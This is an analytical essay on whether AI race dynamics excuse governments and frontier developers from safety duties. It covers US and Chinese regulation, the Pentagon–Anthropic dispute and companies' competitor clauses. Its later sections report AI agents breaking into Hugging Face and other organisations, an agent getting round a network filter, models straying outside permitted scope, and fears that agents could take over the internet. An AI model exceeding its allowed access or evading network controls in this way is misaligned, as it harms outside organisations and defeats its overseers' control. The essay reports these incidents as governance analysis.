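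The second claim affects how much a state would sacrifice by accepting a safety duty. If China is racing but the United States would be worse off joining in, American leaders could no longer say that restraint requires too great a sacrifice of their country. They have no reason to wait for a Chinese promise if holding back is better whatever China does. But if it is better only when China also holds back, their first duty is to find out whether China would, and to make their own restraint visible enough for China to rely on.

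Ordinary competition would remain in either case. A testing rule might still cost American companies sales or let a foreign competitor catch up, and a government could reasonably count those losses against the rule. Arbel and Tokson think governments should weigh such losses as they do when regulating medicines, cars and toxic chemicals, where countries also compete.

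## How do governments use the race when they divide safety duties with firms?

Under the position principle, governments have the duty to make and enforce safety rules, because only they can bind every company in their territory. In the United States, home to most frontier developers, federal officials have often cited the race with China as a reason to leave safety to the companies. China's leaders also talk about international competition, but their government imposes binding duties on Chinese AI firms.

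### The argument that everyone loses

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the American reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month gained does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri thinks this policy defeats itself. Officials and companies describe rules as a handicap against a foreign rival, and each government weakens or postpones its own. But the technology spreads so fast that no country keeps the lead, and all of them then face the dangers of systems that no one was required to check. Abiri does not dispute that there is a race, but he questions whether deregulation would bring the security its supporters promise.

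American politicians and companies often talk this way. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without saddling developers with "European-style regulations". In Paris that year, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Companies made similar arguments when the White House asked for comments on its plans in early 2025. OpenAI wrote that state AI laws could harm both competitiveness and national security. Google wanted federal law to override such laws for frontier models, and Anthropic urged the government to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment.

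These companies gain from lighter rules, so their statements are better evidence of a race narrative than of a norm. Sam Altman came closer to stating the norm in May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", a standard that accepts safety rules only if they don't slow development.

It is harder to show that governments relax their rules because of one another. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025. The House of Representatives then voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In July 2023, China dropped two requirements from its draft rules on generative AI: a general licence before release and a guarantee that a model's output be accurate. But the Biden administration was moving towards more oversight at the time, so China was not responding to looser American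 rules. Abiri concedes that the evidence about Chinese officials' motives is circumstantial, because they deliberate in private.

His claim about security covers cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, biological weapons in the medium term and uncontrollable AI in the long term. All of these dangers cross borders, so a country that lets its companies cut corners can itself be harmed. This is a good argument for keeping the rules that guard against such dangers, but it applies less to other rules. A government that kept strict controls on models that help to design pathogens could repeal a duty to check recruitment software for bias with little loss of national security.

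### Do rules slow a country down?

Abiri argues that deregulation makes strategic sense only if a lead lasts, rules cause serious delay, and arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes. On the first condition, he cites Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though American firms had about ten times as much computing power as Chinese firms and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment in 2024. Some of his other figures are less convincing. The gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3, but it had to shrink once both countries' models were near the top of the scale.

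A short lead also makes a delay more damaging in one respect, because a country that is four months ahead cannot spend six months on testing and stay in front. But Abiri's figures support the view that the lead it would lose is worth less than politicians suppose, since a rival would probably have caught up soon anyway.

The evidence on delay is mixed. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which young companies test products under supervision, and those that took part raised about 15 per cent more funding. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a 1992 law introduced fees that pay for more reviewers. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets in which investors said they wanted clear regulation, but AI is a different market. He also reports, however, that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed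 after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Small banks bore a disproportionate share, and some stopped offering certain loans.

In the most relevant case, the Chinese company Baidu unveiled its chatbot ERNIE Bot in March 2023 but could not offer it to the general public until the end of August. Chinese media blamed the new security assessment. The rules took effect only on 15 August, so Baidu spent much of that time waiting for a procedure to exist. A regulator that had its tests and staff ready could have avoided that part of the delay. Most later models passed within weeks once companies knew which documents to submit, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 generative AI services.

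Good administration can't remove every delay, however. A rule that requires six months of testing will delay a model by six months unless the developer would have tested for that long anyway. Abiri calls the choice between safety and innovation a false one. He may be right about paperwork and reporting, but some safety duties require developers to wait, and a government that imposes them has to argue that the delay is worth it.

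### What Washington left to the companies

The White House titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan's first policy was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and the White House told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds. The plan also called for a government centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But these safety duties fell on public agencies and recipients of public money, and the plan did not require developers to test models or delay releases.

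In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House then proposed a national framework to Congress. The framework would override state laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an automated summary that no editor had yet reviewed. These provisions could cancel duties states have assigned without giving anyone the power to assign new ones.

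Federal policy became less consistent in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for the government to evaluate frontier models with the companies that make them. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, and that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. An administration that had warned against slowing American AI thus kept two of the country's most capable models off the market for 18 days. It was willing to use binding powers despite its belief in a race, but it used them against one company, to control foreign access, and still declined to write general safety rules.

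Pressure to write such rules grew in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the industry should pace frontier development. Trump rejected this, writing that AI needed only one guardrail, a "strong and smart" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, September 2026). At the end of the month he vowed never to "stifle" the technology (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, September 2026).

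On 29 September he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Vance presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The Accord gives the main duty to the firms. "Every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely," in the wording that The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes. Each signatory promises to:

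- monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure that they do not hack into systems
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- name an independent committee of its board to oversee the work

The government therefore also leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors they work with. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will agree on standards in regular meetings with one another. None of the four promises requires a company to hold a model back until it has fixed a problem.

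The Accord also provides no penalty for breaking a promise. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company that falsely claimed to have carried out an audit might break the general law against deceiving consumers or investors, but one that openly abandoned the audits would probably face only criticism.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Experts still disagree about which tests reveal dangerous abilities, and a statute might lock in a poor test for years. The signatories also said that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. The Accord says that the controls matter for "a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them, so its wording does not make safety depend on competition.

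The government kept few duties for itself. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the force must produce a study of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. The force's stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

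### Duties by statute

Several American states have written duties for frontier developers into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Another California law, SB 243, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured users sue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has also assigned duties by statute, in SB 315.

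| | Main safety duties | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | The company and an outside evaluator | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents | New state office and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
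| China's 2023 rules | Security assessment and algorithm filing before public release | Cyberspace Administration | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and fines under other laws |

SB 53, like the Accord, lets each developer write its own plan and decide how much risk to accept, but it makes ignoring that plan illegal. The fines are small, though. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, according to Harris and Cho, so the maximum fine for one violation would equal about eleven minutes of revenue. That sum alone would not deter a company that expected a large gain from releasing early, but a public lawsuit might also drive away customers.

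These laws show that legislators can assign safety duties during a race. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in the same month that Trump ordered the challenge to state AI laws. But she also had the penalties cut from the maximums the legislature had passed, which were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Competition may have influenced that bargain, but so may ordinary lobbying and a wish to match California's law.

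In 2025 OpenAI complained about a "patchwork" of state rules and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. In 2026 it went further and published a blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's main requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a safety condition for government purchases. The commentary objects that the blueprint reads like a list of duties but depends on earlier steps it does not mention. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Less than three weeks later, the company signed an agreement with the president that left the rules voluntary.

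A company in a race would have good reason to ask for a single national law, since a common rule would let it test its models without falling behind. But such a law could also replace stricter state laws and burden OpenAI's smaller rivals more than OpenAI. OpenAI would give better evidence that it is willing to accept a duty if it supported a rule that required more than it already does, or one that left state laws in place.

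### China's rules for its own companies

China shows that competition does not always weaken rules. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 that the country must "occupy the high ground" in critical AI technologies. Yet since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file their algorithms with the state, pass a security assessment and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, enforces these duties.

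A technical standard of February 2024 describes the assessment. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. It must also answer at least 95 per cent of a second set of acceptable questions, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. In July 2026 the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that the two companies were preparing to disable some humanlike AI agents before a new regulation took effect.

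Competition influenced these rules but did not prevent them. Besides dropping the licence and the accuracy requirement, the regulators applied the 2023 rules only to services for the public, so companies can develop models and use them internally without an assessment. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that this lenient approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri agrees that China eased its procedures to avoid slowing development, but notes that it kept its demands on content and security.

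The duties that survived are those the Communist Party cares about most. Every company in the Chinese market must meet them, and leading American chatbots are not officially available there, so any delay they cause leaves domestic rivals roughly level. The assessment mostly covers a model's outputs. It does much less to test whether a model could help to make a biological weapon or escape human control, and official guidance on those dangers has been largely voluntary. China is therefore good evidence that a government can regulate AI firms while pursuing leadership in AI, but weaker evidence that one would impose burdensome duties to reduce catastrophic risks, because few Chinese rules have done so.

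### Who decides how much risk an army may take

The argument for speed is strongest in defence, where falling behind could mean losing a war. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, argue that talk of a race has already lowered the safety standard people expect of military AI. They start from the risk threshold, the level of danger above which someone must act. Engineers cannot show that a system is safe enough until someone has set that level.

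Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, did much of the early work on nuclear power risk. He proposed limiting each person's risk of death to 1 in 10,000 a year, about the level of routine risks that people accept. His design target was 1 in 100 million. He developed these methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union, which he took seriously. He also thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it.

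Khlaaf and West find that no legislature or international body has agreed on a threshold for acceptable AI risk, so companies and AI safety organisations have set their own. These groups justify quick military adoption by the need to stay ahead of China, and they use terms such as "red-teaming" and "safety case" more loosely than safety engineers do. This could weaken a country that rushes to adopt AI, because an enemy can exploit unreliable software in its weapons and command systems.

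The paper overstates how careful governments were during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1963, exposing civilians to fallout without voters' approval. Starr's thresholds were for civilian power stations, where there was less pressure to beat an enemy. The paper also blames AI technologists for most of the change, but in 2026 the Pentagon's own leaders pushed hardest for it.

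On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that opens with a heading about accelerating "America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Defense One (2026) reported that he had to add "any lawful use" language to the department's contracts for AI services.

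No American statute bans fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. The main limit is a defence department directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the defence secretary can change it.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to the American military in 2024 and won a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It barred the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he could not "in good conscience accede". Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow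 to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the new contract language made almost no progress on either use.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. He designated it under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

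Neither side denied that the military should make military decisions. In his statement, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepts that this is the department's role and not a private company's. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models are too unreliable, so that objection could lapse as models improve. Better technology would not resolve his objection to mass surveillance, which was about citizens' rights.

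The Pentagon treated these limits as a risk to its supply chain. In Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complains that Anthropic's terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management. He said in November that the company was a risk if the department's suppliers could not use Claude for the work the department needed.

The courts disagreed about whether the government could punish the refusal. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the law behind that designation as not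 requiring hostile intent. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse an order during an operation and that people might die as a result. They cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and a claim by Anthropic that a possible operation would break its terms. That claim seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

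Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) criticizes the ruling. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) judged a rehearing likely.

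Both sides used international rivalry to support their case. Amodei's statement of 26 February begins with the importance of AI for defeating "our autocratic adversaries". In October, 17 former national security officials told the court that excluding Anthropic could deprive the military of advanced AI while the country competes with China. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports that they warned that no company can keep its safety promises if the Pentagon may blacklist companies for any safeguard it dislikes. People who think a cautious supplier is the greater danger can cite the race as a reason to remove a limit, while those more worried about losing a good supplier can cite it as a reason to tolerate the limit.

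The dispute also reversed the division of duties in the Accord. The administration had told companies to handle the safety of civilian products themselves, but when a company restricted the government's own use on safety grounds, the administration said the decision belonged to the government and penalised the company. The two positions are compatible, since a state has better grounds for controlling its army than for writing a company's test plans. But together they may lead a company to conclude that it can adopt only the safeguards the government does not object to.

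Starr thinks neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should have had the final say. Anthropic was well placed to say that its models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it could decline to sell them for that purpose. But by May the Pentagon had agreed to use the products of eight other technology companies in its classified systems, so one supplier's refusal did not settle national policy. Hegseth had more authority to decide what risks the armed forces should run, but he acted through contracts and a blacklist, without a vote in Congress. If Congress banned a use by law, "any lawful use" would exclude it for every supplier, and no company would lose a contract for insisting on that limit.

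## What have firms done with safety commitments that rivals do not match?

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A developer that publicly promises to hold back a dangerous model runs a similar risk, because a rival that has made no such promise can release one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each put in writing how a rival's carelessness might change their own safeguards. Yet in 2026 several developers stopped work or withheld models while rivals carried on, and at least once a company did more than its written promises required.

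### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic promised to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model became able to do something especially dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy's strongest promise was to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

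Anthropic's policy had some of the effects the company wanted. Anthropic (2026) reports that it developed better filters for dangerous requests to comply with the policy, and that it introduced the third level of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have done so. In this case, competition seems to have raised standards, at least in companies' written policies.

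Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the company's pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did. It separates the precautions Anthropic plans to take in any case from those it recommends to the whole industry, itself included. The company writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

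The gap between what Anthropic promises to do and what it recommends that developers do is widest for the most dangerous models. For a model that could help a team of experts create a biological weapon far deadlier than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses, extended to more kinds of request. But it recommends that developers show that even attackers with plenty of money and staff could not reliably misuse or steal such a model, which would probably take much stronger security. The new policy also commits Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to grade itself publicly on nonbinding safety goals.

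Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but slower laboratory studies have not shown that the risk is high either. These unclear results make it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had meanwhile come to put competitiveness and growth first. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be beyond any single company, since the research organisation RAND considers full protection against the best state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time he saw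 little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Only the last of these reasons is directly about rivals, but the others depend on it. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if a safeguard was too hard to build. That difficulty is a reason to drop the promise only if stopping would be worse than carrying on, and Anthropic argues that it would be, because of what its competitors would do in the meantime. Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected a careless rival to force it to choose between the promise and its place in the industry, though it admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

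People close to the policy disagree about how firm the promise had been. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a contributor to the policy, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2024 version, for example, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post cited an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its AI "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". A reader who saw only the main promise could easily have missed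 the escape clause.

Anthropic had also narrowed a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it introduced its third level of safeguards, it stopped requiring that level to prevent sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It explained that only a few employees could steal one and that they hardly affected the risk. That may be right, but a company that writes its own standard can usually find a reason to change it.

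### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.0 replaced the old pledge with conditional commitments, promises of restraint that hold only if rivals do the same or only while the company is far enough ahead. An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

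If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe. It would stop delaying if it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a serious effort to catch up but does not promise to delay.

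This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is usually what people mean when they say a company cannot wait. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about all its competitors before it has to wait, so uncertainty favours going ahead. Under the earlier versions, the company would hold back by default, though a rival's recklessness could justify an exception. Since February, the default has been to go ahead.

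A promise of this kind can still help if the companies are in an assurance game, because a believable promise to match careful rivals gives those rivals a reason to be careful. Anthropic may also be more likely to keep a modest promise than a demanding one. But rivals have to believe that Anthropic would notice their care and respond to it, and the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still included the appendix.

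### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. Under it, the company will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the outside world had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause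 drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's because OpenAI can relax its rules only after a rival releases something dangerous. If every developer followed OpenAI's clause exactly, a race to the bottom could not start, because each would have to wait for another to go first. But one developer that did not follow the clause could start the race. The others would still have to stay safer than that developer, but they could relax their own rules most of the way to its level.

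The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's product becomes less safe. If anyone can already get instructions for a weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot that provides them may add little danger. That reasoning works for some kinds of misuse but not for accidents, since each badly controlled system can cause its own accidents. OpenAI makes all these judgments itself. An internal group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result.

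Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It said some precautions lose much of their value to society unless all relevant companies take them, and that whether it adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require a rival to have released anything dangerous.

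Some of the most ambitious safety promises may remain voluntary, even though California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond them.

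OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power it needed. A developer that adds such monitoring alone has less computing power left for improving its models, the kind of disadvantage the competitor clauses are meant to limit. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level, for cybersecurity. It still released the model, with stronger safeguards.

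### What the companies held back in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Anthropic found that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

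OpenAI paused training of its top models again in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI's report attributed the decision to an agent that got round a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

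OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg mentioned a delay at Meta but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

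The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that, in its latest delay, Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

| Step | Trigger | Scope | Length | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
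| OpenAI's summer pause | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Anthropic stopped some work, but after breaches by its own models |
| Anthropic's summer halt | Break-ins by its models during tests | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | OpenAI stopped some training, but after its own incident |
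| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's unauthorised internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | No known case |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope | Public release planned for October | No new date when reported | No, Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
| Meta's Muse | Safety and security concerns | Launch of one model | Not disclosed | No known case |
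| Anthropic's autumn delay | No incident, according to its chief executive | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining, open-ended for releases | No, Google's releases continued until at least 18 November |

These cases refute the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped training its best models without a promise from Anthropic or Google to do the same. It said in November that it had done so despite losing ground to competitors, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The cases are still consistent with a weaker claim, that competition limits how long a company will wait. The training pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says leading American developers are rarely more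 than a few months apart.

The longest delay came from Anthropic, which believed it was well ahead. In a post last October, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. One case proves little, but this one fits both Armstrong and colleagues' prediction about clear leaders and Anthropic's written promise to wait only while it is ahead.

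### Did rivals have a chance to follow?

OpenAI's September pause did not show whether its rivals were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. The difference appears only in how other companies react when one stops, and rivals learned of this pause too late. It began on 20 September and became public about five days later, so rivals knew about it for less than a week before it ended. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, when it probably did not know that OpenAI had stopped.

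OpenAI announced only on 23 October that it had resumed. For about three weeks, outsiders could have thought it was still paused, and in that time Google began to release its Gemini 4 models. This is weak evidence that Google would not have matched a longer pause, since Google must have trained those models earlier, and Demis Hassabis had said in January only that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined it.

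Fudenberg and Koh's warning about slow news applies here. An 11-day pause that the public learns about halfway through gives rivals almost no chance to respond, even if they want to.

Anthropic's autumn delay is even harder to observe. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining by more than a month to protect the new model against theft. A false statement there could have legal consequences, which makes the prospectus more reliable than a blog post.

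### Why did they stop?

Most of these steps followed an incident, and a developer has selfish reasons to stop when its agents are breaking into other companies' computers. The next break-in could damage its own systems, drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations might have grounds to sue. In terms of Han and colleagues' model, the danger to the careless developer had grown large enough to deter it. OpenAI carried out a safety duty by stopping, but its conduct does not show that it would do so if the danger fell only on other people.

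The pauses also left much of the business running. OpenAI's summer pause covered one stage of training. Anthropic released updates of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, shortly before announcing its hold on new releases. A partial pause can still be useful. Anthropic says that it moved staff to security during its delay and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found.

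Anthropic's autumn delay is the better test of restraint, because Amodei says that no actual or suspected incident prompted it. But the timing was convenient, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches points out that the company then presented the delay to the public as leadership, although before the listing it had described the same delay to investors as a risk, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

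The filing shows that Anthropic had chosen the delay at least a month before the essay. The listing may explain why Anthropic publicised the delay better than it explains why Anthropic chose it. A planned share sale gives a company reasons both to release models quickly and to delay them, because investors want growth and new products but also fear a disaster that would destroy the value of their shares. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays". The share price rose by about 7 or 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

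Nothing in the February policy clearly required Anthropic to wait. Amodei's remark that American developers are usually only a few months apart suggests that the company lacked the clear lead that would have triggered its promise to delay. So after reducing its commitments in February, Anthropic did more in the autumn than it had promised. Written commitments are therefore an imperfect guide to conduct, since a company may do more or less than it promised. Rivals and the public also can't rely much on restraint that a company can end whenever it likes.

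### Amodei's plan

The November essay was a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which on 12 September had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of the same name. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up work on their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he feared would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

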